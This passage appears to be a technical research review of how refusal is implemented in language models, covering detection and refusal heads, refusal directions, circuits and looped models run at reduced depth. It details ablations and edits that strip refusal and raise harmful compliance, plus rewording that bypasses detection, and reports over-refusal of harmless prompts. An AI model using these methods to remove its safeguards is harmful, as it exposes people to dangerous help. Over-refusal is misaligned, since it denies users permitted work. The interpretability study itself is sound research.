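The patching result is the best evidence that the late stage uses the early one, at least in five of the six models. Chu and colleagues present it as the answer to the objection that some still earlier component drives both the detection heads and the refusal heads. Strictly, a shared cause can't explain the ablation result either, because removing one of two parallel effects should leave the other unchanged. But patching is the stronger test, because values taken from an almost identical prompt are less likely than zeros to cause general damage to the model.

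The backward effects are larger than the forward ones in every model. This is expected when several sources can each supply the harm signal, as in the earlier example of a block that promotes refusal if either of two heads is active. Even in the five models where the link is clear, 65% to 80% of the gap remains after the forward swap, so there must be substantial redundancy or much that the detection score misses.

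Chu and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-3's route from detection to refusal is more diffuse, or partly bypasses the heads they found, and they note that its gap was small to begin with. But LLaMA-3 was the most sensitive model in a separate test with adversarial prompts. Removing the top 1% of the whole circuit cut its share of safe replies from 75% to 2%, compared with a drop from 54% to 40% in LLaMA-2. That test removed all three kinds of component together, so LLaMA-3 may depend heavily on its neurons or refusal heads while getting its harm signal from somewhere else.

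### How long the mapped chain is

A path can pass through several stages and still be short. The shortest route through all three groups goes from the embedding of "bomb" to a detection head, a safety neuron, a refusal head, and then the output. Its length is three, in models that mostly have 64 blocks or more, so it would count as short by any standard used so far.

The real chain may be much longer, because the patching takes the detection heads' output as given. What a detection head copies and where it attends could both depend on many blocks before it, as with the last-layer head described earlier.

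The length of the path from the detection heads to the refusal heads is similarly uncertain. Chu and colleagues say they swapped the detection heads' output while holding all other computation fixed, although their argument only requires holding the upstream computation fixed. If the blocks in between kept their original values, the measured effect travelled directly from the detection heads to the refusal heads. If those blocks were recomputed after the swap, the effect includes paths of every length between the two, and the percentages would be little evidence that the link is short.

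One test gives some reason to doubt the shortest path, in which the detection heads merely copy alarming words from the embedding. Chu and colleagues measured the heads' signal on harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from an over-refusal benchmark. In the three models they checked, the signal was only 26% to 34% as strong as on truly harmful prompts, and it was weaker still on hard maths problems. If the heads were only copying alarming words, harmless prompts full of those words should have produced a stronger signal. Some earlier processing of context seems to reach the heads or determine when they attend.

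Other interventions are consistent with harm detection coming before refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model along the harm direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing its judgment of the request. We would expect this one-way effect if harm detection feeds into refusal. That order would also explain why a model can judge a request harmless and still refuse it, as the paper notes.

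*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines the link between attention heads and the refusal direction. It extracts a direction common to refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions the model can't answer. In all three models, removing the top five heads for this direction weakened the signal along it more than removing random heads did. Patching the same heads into control prompts strengthened the signal. The paper notes that this doesn't establish a complete circuit. The experiments also measured the size of a projection, which can change without any reply changing.

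### Refusals that form over several output tokens

The chain described so far runs within a single pass through the network, from the request to the first token of the reply. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* argues that a single pass isn't enough in at least one model, Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers replace the single MLP with 128 smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

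Sarvam-30B often refuses a harmful request in English but answers the same request in Hindi or Tamil, even though it seems to detect the harm in each language. Around layer 11, the harm direction is nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the others. The difference between refused and answered requests is almost at right angles to that direction at every layer, and grows in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. *HARC* found a closer alignment between the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, but it built its directions differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict. By Sarvam-30B's last layer, the experts most associated with harm in English barely overlap with those for the other languages.

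The experimenters then added the harm direction at layer 10 in one pass and measured the log-probability of a refusal token at later layers.

| Layer | Without the addition | With the addition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

The text describes the effect as decaying within about two layers, but the table shows most of it still there at layer 12, and it is clearly gone by the output. Adding the direction again at every generated token, by contrast, made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases. The repeated addition worked well at layers 5 to 10 but was much weaker by layers 12 to 14, so whatever converts harm into refusal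 probably begins around there.

The two experiments are hard to compare directly because one reads a token's log-probability at each layer and the other judges finished replies. A log-probability of −38 is less than one chance in $10^{16}$, so the model was almost certainly about to write something other than a refusal at that point, perhaps the start of its reasoning. Adding the direction once could still have influenced the decision without making a refusal token likely at that position. A better control would add the direction once, let the model write its full reply, and judge that reply.

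Still, the result suggests a kind of path that the earlier counts leave out. A model that has written ten tokens has run ten times, and information can get from one run to the next in two ways. First, later positions can attend to the vectors stored at earlier positions, but an attention block in layer 20 can read only the vectors that entered layer 20 at those positions. Such a path can cross any number of tokens, but it can only move to later layers, so in a 64-block model its length never exceeds 64.

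The other way is through the chosen token. The model uses the output at the top of the stack to pick a token, and that token's embedding enters at the bottom of the next run. A route through ten successive tokens can therefore pass through up to 640 blocks. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a choice among 100,000 tokens. Picking a token is also a discrete step that gradients can't pass through, so the method that Veit and colleagues used on image networks would miss this route.

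Adding a harm direction at every token doesn't prove that refusal uses this longer route, because each run gets a fresh signal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separate the two routes more cleanly in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They shifted the activations of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. This changed 39% of the replies to compliance when the model's original reasoning text was left in place, 70% when there was no reasoning text, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning during the intervention.

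Finally, they kept the new reasoning text and switched the intervention off. The model still complied in 48% of cases. Only the text differed from an ordinary run, so it must have produced about half of the effect by itself. This is direct evidence that part of this model's refusal decision runs through its own earlier output. But Yang and colleagues tested only one model and didn't establish which statements in the reasoning caused the change. They scored replies with a classifier because keyword matching recognised only 36% of this model's refusals.

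The written reasoning affects refusal in other models too. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They generated five reasoning texts per prompt and five replies per text. Replies that followed the same text were much more consistent than replies to the same prompt in general. Much of the decision therefore depends on what the model happens to write while reasoning.

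How early the reasoning determines whether a model refuses varies with training. For prompts where the reasoning made the most difference, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's first sentence often determined the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning could produce opposite results, one consistent refusal and the other consistent compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that removing a refusal direction worked less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

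Even without a separate reasoning stage, whether a model refuses can remain undetermined for more than one token. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) finds that in small chat models, refusal is determined over an early stretch of the reply, and that restoring the harm direction during that stretch brings back some refusals.

When a model writes a page of reasoning before it answers, a single measurement at the last marker covers only the first part of the path, and the refusal log-odds there may be close to meaningless. The same measurement may be a good guide for a chat model that opens with "I cannot".

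### Components that push against refusal

Some components lower the chance of a refusal, even on prompts that the model ends up refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* estimates each block's total effect in Sarvam-30B by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the refusal token's logit. The estimate is +9.5 for the experts in the last layer, −8.9 for the attention block in the same layer, and near zero for every other layer. The two effects in the last layer nearly cancel, similar to how Ahmad and colleagues found that later neurons oppose earlier ones in other tasks.

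Halving the output of that attention block made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered before and raised perplexity by 9%. The model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Cutting the output to a quarter made it refuse only 37% of the harmful requests and nearly doubled perplexity, so the model evidently needs the block for other things too. Doubling the experts' output, rather than reducing the attention block's, damaged the text. Removing the few heads that seemed most responsible had no effect, but most of those runs ended before the model had given a clear answer.

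A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a similar pair, with experts at +10.2 in layer 47 and attention at −10.2 in layer 40. In direct attribution, this model's attention blocks had almost no effect, so the attention in layer 40 must affect refusal mainly by changing what later blocks write.

A model can also fail to refuse because some components promote a competing answer, even if none suppresses refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Models often answer these questions when the prompt demands a single letter, although they would refuse them in open-ended form. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads that promote the answer letter, in roughly layers 24 to 31, raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. The increase was even smaller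 in Qwen3-8B, so competition from these heads explains only part of the missing refusals.

In reasoning models, the opposition to refusal can come very late in the text. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of a model's reasoning about a harmful request. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning before the answer begins. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

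Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe may partly detect harm, because its training examples of refusal came from harmful prompts and its examples of compliance from harmless conversations. The plateau would then mean that the model still represents the request as harmful, and the drop would mean that this information doesn't reach the tokens from which the answer starts.

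On either reading, particular attention heads contribute to the failure. Yin and colleagues ran the probe separately on each head's output at the point where the score drops, and found that a small number of heads, scattered over the deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. In the two distilled DeepSeek models for which they give baselines, that share had been between 19% and 38%. They caution that later components can compensate for an ablation, and that removing too many heads makes the text collapse.

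## How many parallel routes carry refusal

Refusal could depend on one route through the network or on hundreds, regardless of their length. Fifty attention heads that each read "bomb" from the embedding and raise the score of "I" would form fifty parallel routes of length one, so disabling one head would change very little. A chain through 60 blocks would be a single long route, and breaking any link would stop it.

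If the fifty heads all wrote along the same direction in the residual stream, removing that direction would greatly weaken refusal, but removing the heads one at a time would have little effect.

### One coordinate with many writers and readers

The refusal coordinate $z$ is the amount of the residual stream $h$ that lies along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ at one token position. The stream is the embedding $h_0$ plus the outputs $o_i$ of the blocks so far, so the coordinate is a sum as well:

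$$z = \hat{r} \cdot h = \hat{r} \cdot h_0 + \sum_i \hat{r} \cdot o_i$$

Each block adds a positive, negative or zero amount to the refusal coordinate $z$. Leaving normalisation aside, a later neuron with input weights $w$ responds to $w \cdot h$, and the refusal coordinate contributes $(w \cdot \hat{r})\,z$ to that. This contribution depends on the total $z$, regardless of which blocks supplied it. If 40 blocks write to $z$ and 100 neurons read it, 4,000 routes pass through that one number, and removing the direction $\hat{r}$ cuts all of them.

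Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, scored each attention head in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by how specifically it writes along the refusal direction at the last marker. The top head, in layer 16, had 11.7% of the total score. The top ten, one of which wrote against refusal, had 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written along the direction at that position.

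The stream at the last marker is nevertheless narrow. Its participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions vary appreciably, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal axis. Ten equally variable axes give a ratio of 10. Reblitz-Richardson measured between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models from different families, although their streams have thousands of dimensions. This probably has little to do with refusal in particular, because the stream at a fixed marker can vary only through what attention brings in.

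Blocks that contribute to the refusal direction can also differ a lot in what else they write to the residual stream. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that the individual dimensions each block writes to most strongly differed from block to block, and that the refusal direction appeared only in the sum of the blocks' outputs. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2, one early attention block contributed more to the direction than many blocks closer to the layer where they measured it. Its signal had crossed 7 to 10 layers, evidently without much loss, which skip connections make possible.

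### A compact circuit in Qwen2.5-7B

The best evidence that few connections carry refusal comes from Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, who compared two runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same harmful prompts. One run was normal, and in the other they removed the refusal direction at every layer. They used EAP-IG to find the edges that account for the difference in the refusal coordinate at layer 15, summed over all prompt tokens. A connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, recovered 98.8% of the difference, and ablating that circuit removed 93.9%.

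They then tested whether the coordinate explains the loss of refusal, using the 3,000 top-ranked edges instead of the 699-edge circuit. Ablating these edges moved the refusal log-odds from 4.94 to −9.73. Restoring only the layer-15 coordinate, at every prompt token, brought the log-odds back to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss. Restoring the whole layer-15 state necessarily brought them back to exactly 4.94, because the later layers then received their ordinary input. In freely written replies, ablating the edges cut the refusal rate from 93.8% to 20.3%.

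The part of the circuit after layer 15 is larger. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu joined the 699 edges to another 10,000 that lead from layer 15 to the output, and this two-stage circuit had a faithfulness of 85.6%. When they searched directly for a connected circuit from input to output, it needed 21,605 edges to reach 86.5%. However, the two-stage circuit passes the entire layer-15 state from the first stage to the second, so this result doesn't show that the coordinate alone is enough.

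With 2,000 edges after layer 15, the second stage reached 70.5% faithfulness, and increasing the number to 10,000 added only 15 points. A minority of the later connections seems to account for most of the faithfulness, with many others each adding a little. The two halves have different targets, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn against comparing edge counts in such cases, so the counts of 699 and 10,000 are not good evidence that many more components read the coordinate than write it.

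A bigger problem is that the corrupted run removes the refusal direction. Suppose a head in layer 5 detects "bomb" and writes this along another direction, and a head in layer 12 converts that signal into the refusal coordinate. The layer-5 head may write the same output in both runs, in which case its edge scores zero. The 699 edges can therefore omit harm detection entirely. The design also makes the 94.2% less surprising, because the edges were ranked by their effect on the coordinate, so repairing the coordinate should undo most of the damage from ablating them.

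Results for sycophancy suggest that the size of a circuit depends on how the two compared runs differ. With only the sycophancy coordinate corrupted, connected circuits of about 15,000 edges recovered between 77% and 101% of the difference. When the runs differed in their instructions, with one telling the model to be sycophantic, a circuit for the coordinate needed 200,000 edges to recover 83%. A refusal circuit based on harmful and harmless prompts might also need many more edges. EAP-IG also returns only one high-scoring circuit, and a different set of edges might do equally well.

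### Removing one layer or one head

A 2026 replication of the single-direction experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested whether refusal depends on layer 12, the "master" layer, where the direction has the strongest effect. Removing layer 12's direction at every layer led the model to comply with 97 of 100 harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer also gave 97, and doing so at every layer except 12 gave 98.

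This result shows that layer 12's contribution can't produce a refusal by itself when it lasts for only one layer. The removal at layer 11 had already deleted most of what earlier layers had written, and the removal at layer 13 deleted most of what layer 12 then added. The test doesn't show whether the other layers could produce a refusal without layer 12, so it doesn't prove that layer 12 is dispensable.

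A better test is to stop only one layer from writing along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson did this by editing the output weights of the attention and MLP blocks in one layer, chosen separately for each model.

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% |

After the edit, Llama still refused about half of the requests it had refused before, as we would expect if other layers can also supply the refusal signal. In the other two models, the edited layer looks more like a bottleneck.

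Even in OLMo, the outcome depends on how one removes the direction. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted it at every token from the residual stream after layer 16, refusal rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way, all with coherent replies. Deleting any of five random directions instead changed nothing, so the model uses this direction for something related to refusal. Later layers can write along the direction again, which may explain why refusal persisted but not why it increased.

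Single heads matter even less than single layers. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) paired prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused with prompts it answered. They copied one head's output at the final token from the answered prompt into the refused one. The three most effective heads, all in layers 29 and 30, each reversed only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. None of the 15 reported heads reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. By comparison, steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 cut over-refusal from 55% to about 18%.

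These numbers suggest that refusal is spread across many heads, and Maskey and colleagues cautiously interpret them that way. But ten prompts are very few. A head that reversed 26% of refusals of harmful requests would still reverse none of the ten about one time in twenty. Patching only at the final token also misses heads that act at the request's tokens, as detection heads might.

### Blocking many components at once

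Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the outputs of selected attention and MLP blocks before those outputs reached the residual stream. They first edited every component below a chosen layer, then restored components one at a time, each time choosing the one whose restoration made the least difference. The sets that remained edited contained 28% to 48% of the components. Editing only these sets produced 88% to 101% as much harmful compliance as removing the direction from the stream itself. In Phi-4-Mini, the set had 11 of 29 components: two attention blocks and nine MLPs.

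They also blocked only the components outside the set. This had just 1.6% of the full effect in Gemma-2-2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-Mini, so refusal in these two models needs the components in the set but not the others. Yet across the four models, the sets supply only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction as it normally forms. If blocking the source of the rest barely affects refusal, harmful requests must normally produce far more refusal signal than the model needs.

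The corresponding figures were 17.8% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% for Qwen3-4B. Siu and colleagues take this as a sign that these models encode refusal more redundantly. But if either group of components could sustain refusal alone, blocking only one would not reduce it. In Qwen3-4B, blocking the set had 91% of the full effect and blocking the rest had 35%. These add up to more than 100%, so some refusals probably needed signal from both groups. Part of the 17.8% and 34.6% may also come from harmful requests that the models answer anyway, since removing a randomly rotated direction already scored about 11% in each model.

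A threshold would explain another of their findings. At the start of the search, with everything blocked, freeing any one component made almost no difference. By the end, freeing one more component could bring back a noticeable share of refusals. Suppose 20 blocks each add 1 to the refusal coordinate, and the model refuses when the total reaches 11:

- With nothing blocked the total is 20, and removing any one block leaves 19, so no block seems to matter.
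- With all 20 blocked, freeing one gives a total of 1 and no refusal.
- With 10 blocked the total is 10, and freeing any one of them restores refusal.

The same block is irrelevant in the first two cases but decisive in the third. Ablating components one at a time in an intact model tests only the first case, which could be why the head patching found so little.

The sets are also not unique. In more than half of the search steps, components were nearly tied. When Siu and colleagues broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version of the set and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some, while harmful compliance on the test prompts varied by at most 2.8 points.

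### Features that become active after others are removed

Unlike the blocks in the threshold example, some model components do seem to change when another is removed. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for features close to the refusal direction that must be set to zero for the model to answer a harmful prompt.

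On the prompts in question, 77 of the 110 features found in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 found in Gemma were already at zero. Setting these to zero should change nothing, but leaving them out of the ablation made it much less effective. Llama answered 372 of 861 harmful prompts instead of about 600, and Gemma answered 103 instead of about 280. The inactive features must have become active once the others were set to zero, and then helped restore refusal.

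This looks more like a true backup than the proportional opposition that Ahmad and colleagues found in other tasks. But a feature registers only above a threshold, so a component that an earlier feature was partly cancelling could also read as zero until that feature disappeared. These features are probably not all specific to refusal, because most had descriptions related to punctuation or programming, and zeroing a larger set made Llama's replies degenerate.

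### Refusals that one direction does not remove

GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is the clearest exception to the single-direction result. Reblitz-Richardson tried three directions on a varied set of harmful requests. The direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and the direction from the last token of the reasoning turned none. The direction averaged over the reasoning stopped refusal in 88% of cases, but only because the text became incoherent.

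The stream at this model's last marker is as narrow as in the others, with a participation ratio of 12.8, so a narrow stream doesn't guarantee that one direction controls refusal. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the refusal is spread across the reasoning. Each time the model generates a token, it can detect harm again, in the request or in what it has already written about it. These repeated detections are also parallel routes, spread over tokens as well as layers. Three directions failed, but a fourth, or a small group of directions, might still work.

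Refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals) may partly use separate routes from refusals of harmful ones, even in ordinary chat models. Maskey and colleagues studied cases such as a request to translate a sentence about making chlorine gas. At layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for over-refusals varied by task and had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing the harmful-request direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but over-refusals only from 55% to 25%. Steering fitted to each task eliminated over-refusals but also cut refusals of harmful requests to 30%, so the two kinds of refusal must share much of their mechanism.

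### Training refusal into different parts of a model

Another way to look for alternative routes is to train different parts of a model to refuse. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used EAP-IG to rank the MLP channels of several models. They then strengthened refusal by changing only the top 15% or 20% of those channels, less than 5% of all weights. As a control, they applied the same training to the lowest-ranked channels. The table averages their results over five categories of harm.

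| Model | Channels changed | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest-ranked | 44.7% | 1.3% | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Highest-ranked | 65.0% | 5.6% | 59.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 22.6% | 0.4% | 22.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Lowest-ranked | 65.4% | 8.2% | 57.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Highest-ranked | 69.0% | 5.6% | 63.4 |

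The choice of channels mattered a lot in Llama, but in Gemma the lowest-ranked channels worked nearly as well, so training can produce refusals from many places in that model. Gemma's refusals before this training did not necessarily use those channels. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that redundant pathways may remain outside the circuits they find, and they ran each experiment with only one random seed.

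They also found that the top channels for different kinds of harm overlap heavily. In Llama, any two categories shared an average of 73% of their channels, compared with 20% expected by chance. They conclude that one sparse subnetwork handles refusal for all five categories. But they ranked channels by comparing runs in which the same harmful prompt was followed by the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer. The ranking may therefore have identified channels that continue a refusal once it has begun, which would be similar for every kind of harm. This would also explain why the channels were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, while most other experiments point to the middle layers. Early layers would process the opening words, and the last layer would help choose the next word.

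### Whether refusal behaves like an ensemble

Veit and colleagues compared a residual network to an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined, because removing one block hardly mattered and removing more raised the error gradually. Refusal fits the first finding fairly well. Removing a single head rarely matters, dozens of heads write along the refusal direction in OLMo, and two models can lose over a third of the usual signal with little effect. The one-layer edits that eliminated refusal in OLMo and Qwen don't fit as well, since an ensemble should still work without one layer's contribution.

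The second part is harder to check because refusal is close to a yes-or-no outcome. In the example with 20 blocks, the refusal coordinate falls steadily with each block removed, but the model keeps refusing until the tenth is removed, then stops. Refusal rates could therefore drop sharply even if the underlying contributions add up as they would in an ensemble, so log-odds are a better measure for this comparison.

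Being able to remove refusal by deleting one direction is not evidence against an ensemble of paths. In an image classifier, deleting the output score for "cat" would remove every path's contribution to that score, however many paths there were. The refusal direction may play a similar role partway through the network, where the contributions of many paths add up.

What an ensemble needs is members that fail at different times. If $n$ writers each estimate how harmful a request is, with error variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors, the variance of their average is

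$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging over 67 uncorrelated writers reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/67$. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance only falls to about $0.51\,\sigma^2$, slightly more than the $0.5\,\sigma^2$ from averaging two independent writers.

Refusal writers probably share some errors because they share some inputs. The detection heads that Chu and colleagues patched are a shared input in most of their models, though most of the refusal heads' extra signal on harmful prompts remained after the detection heads' output was swapped. Removing writers one at a time can't reveal this dependence, because the shared input stays intact. A better test would record every writer's contribution on many harmful prompts, including some the model wrongly answers, and check whether the contributions drop on the same prompts.

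In the extreme case, fifty heads all read "bomb" directly from the embedding. Refusal would still work if any one head, or even twenty, were removed, but a user could bypass all fifty by writing "explosive device" instead.

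## What happens to refusal when depth is removed

Ablating heads, directions or single layers leaves most of a model's depth in place. Shortening the whole computation is a less precise test but more informative about path length. As depth is removed, refusal should outlast skills that need many steps if it runs on short paths, and fail early if it depends on a long chain of steps.

Recurrent-depth models suit this test because they apply one group of layers several times, and whoever runs the model chooses the number of repetitions, or loops. Running fewer loops removes depth without changing any weights. Azizi and colleagues did this with five models and compared how quickly refusal, maths ability and harm detection declined.

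### Two kinds of looped model

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, the family behind four of the five models. Ouro runs its entire stack of layers four times. The version with 1.4 billion parameters has 24 layers of two blocks each, so a full run has 192 blocks in sequence. Running only one loop limits paths to 48 blocks. It also removes three-quarters of the paths of length one and 99.9% of those of length five.

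Stopping an ordinary model early skips its later layers, including any last-layer head that reads "bomb" directly from the embedding, so a lost refusal could have depended on either a short path or a long one. This ambiguity doesn't arise when Ouro is stopped after a full loop, because every loop uses the same weights. The short path from the embedding through such a head to the output already exists in the first loop, so if such paths were enough for a refusal, one loop should be enough too.

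The fifth model, Huginn-0125, loops only its middle layers. Its entry and exit sections run once each. Its developers trained it with an average of 32 loops. Running fewer loops leaves the exit section in place, much like skipping the middle layers of an ordinary model.

### Refusal and maths with fewer loops

Azizi and colleagues used 260 harmful prompts, 200 harmless ones and 120 maths problems from GSM8K. They labelled the replies with a judge model and also checked for common refusal openings. The last column gives the share of replies to harmful prompts that passed their coherence filter, which discards repetitive text.

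| Model | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy | Replies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 | 92% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 | 88% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 | 59% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 | 100% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 | 99% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 | 38% |
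| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.800 | 100% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 0.783 | 100% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.517 | 96% |

(The Thinking versions had extra fine-tuning on reasoning.)

At two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 89% of its full-depth maths accuracy but helps with about 53 harmful requests, up from 10, a rise far too large to be chance. The loss of refusal looks bigger when measured by this fivefold increase than by the refusal gap, because the increase starts from such a small number. The gap is still 78% of its full-depth value, which isn't far below 89%, and with only 120 problems the maths score is uncertain by about eight points either way.

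The difference is clearer at one loop, where the same model keeps 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy. The refusal fraction minus the maths fraction is −0.237 (95% confidence interval −0.430 to −0.046). That result depends on the 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts whose replies passed the filter. The difference is −0.194 for Ouro-1.4B and −0.090 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, but both intervals include zero, so refusal clearly fell faster than maths in only one of the three models.

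Whether refusal fails before other skills also depends on the skill compared. Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro-1.4B-Thinking on harder problems. At two loops it kept 83% of its score on OlympiadBench, 70% on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA and 54% on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition. At one loop it kept under 5% on all three. In this model, refusal therefore fails before grade-school arithmetic but degrades less than competition maths. The comparison is rough because the harder tasks need long written solutions, which give small errors more chances to accumulate than a short refusal does.

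Huginn-0125 as released has a refusal gap of only 0.333, so Azizi and colleagues first fine-tuned it to refuse, applying the training loss at the final loop. The gap rose to 0.570 and harmful compliance fell to 0.031. Cutting the loops from 32 to 8 changed these only slightly, to 0.523 and 0.040. At 4 loops the gap was 0.453, but harmful compliance rose to 0.194, with 84% of replies passing the filter. This confirms that refusal weakens at low depth, but without maths scores for Huginn, which they don't report, it doesn't show that refusal weakens before other abilities.

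The depth a refusal needs also varies from prompt to prompt. For Ouro-1.4B, picking with hindsight the smallest number of loops that gave the right behaviour on each prompt produced a gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops, compared with 0.712 for the unfiltered replies at full depth. Picking the best of four replies will always look better than taking one, so part of that gain is luck. Still, many harmful requests evidently don't need all four loops.

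### Checks on the scoring

The coherence filter matters most at one loop. In one reply about plagiarism detection, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking wrote ".com" nearly 200 times in a row. The judge still scored it as harmful compliance, but the filter removed it. Filtering makes the main effect smaller. For this model, going from four loops to one reduces the refusal gap by 0.863 without the filter and by 0.694 with it.

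Azizi and colleagues also varied how they collected the replies. They let the models write freely in one set, cut off the reasoning after a fixed length and forced an answer in another, and trimmed each prompt's replies to the same length at every depth in a third. Before filtering, the refusal gaps differed between these sets by at most 0.035 at two or more loops, and by up to 0.156 at one loop.

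The last measurement compares the probability of a fixed sentence that begins to comply with that of a fixed refusal, so it needs no generated text. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the complying sentence was more probable on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and on 77.0% at one loop. On harmless prompts, the share rose only from 76% to 78%. The other two models give weaker support. In Ouro-1.4B, the log-probabilities shifted towards compliance on harmful prompts, but the share of prompts favouring compliance didn't rise. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect on this measure, although its harmful compliance in written replies rose almost tenfold.

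Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's replies suggest why. Asked how to commit insider trading, the model at one loop reasoned that the request was illegal, then gave three generic steps surrounded by warnings. Comparing two opening sentences can't detect a refusal that disappears between the reasoning and the reply. The example also shows how mild some of the "harmful" help is. A larger judge model put this model's harmful compliance at one loop at 0.204 instead of 0.344, though it also found that compliance rose as loops decreased.

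### Other results from the same family

Using 330 harmful prompts, Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Ouro becomes less harmful as the number of loops increases. The trend continued up to eight loops, twice the number used in most of its training, though its scores on general knowledge slipped.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found a less regular pattern. On plain harmful requests, Ouro-1.4B gave harmful replies 25.9%, 39.3%, 26.9% and 24.4% of the time at one, two, three and four loops. For Ouro-2.6B the rates were 41.1%, 21.7%, 29.6% and 28.3%. They used different prompts, a different judge and no coherence filter. Their judge doesn't count vague or minimal text as harmful, so broken replies may have lowered the smaller model's rate at one loop, where the filter used by Azizi and colleagues rejected 41% of replies. That wouldn't explain why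 the larger model gives the fewest harmful replies at two loops.

Fine-tuning can greatly change how the rate of harmful replies varies with depth. After Wang and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B to check its intended answer before replying, harmful replies fell to 9.0% at two loops but were 31.9% at four. The two-loop model achieved this partly by refusing 62.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 1.2% at four loops. The rate of harmful replies alone would make half depth look much safer, because it doesn't count refusals of safe prompts.

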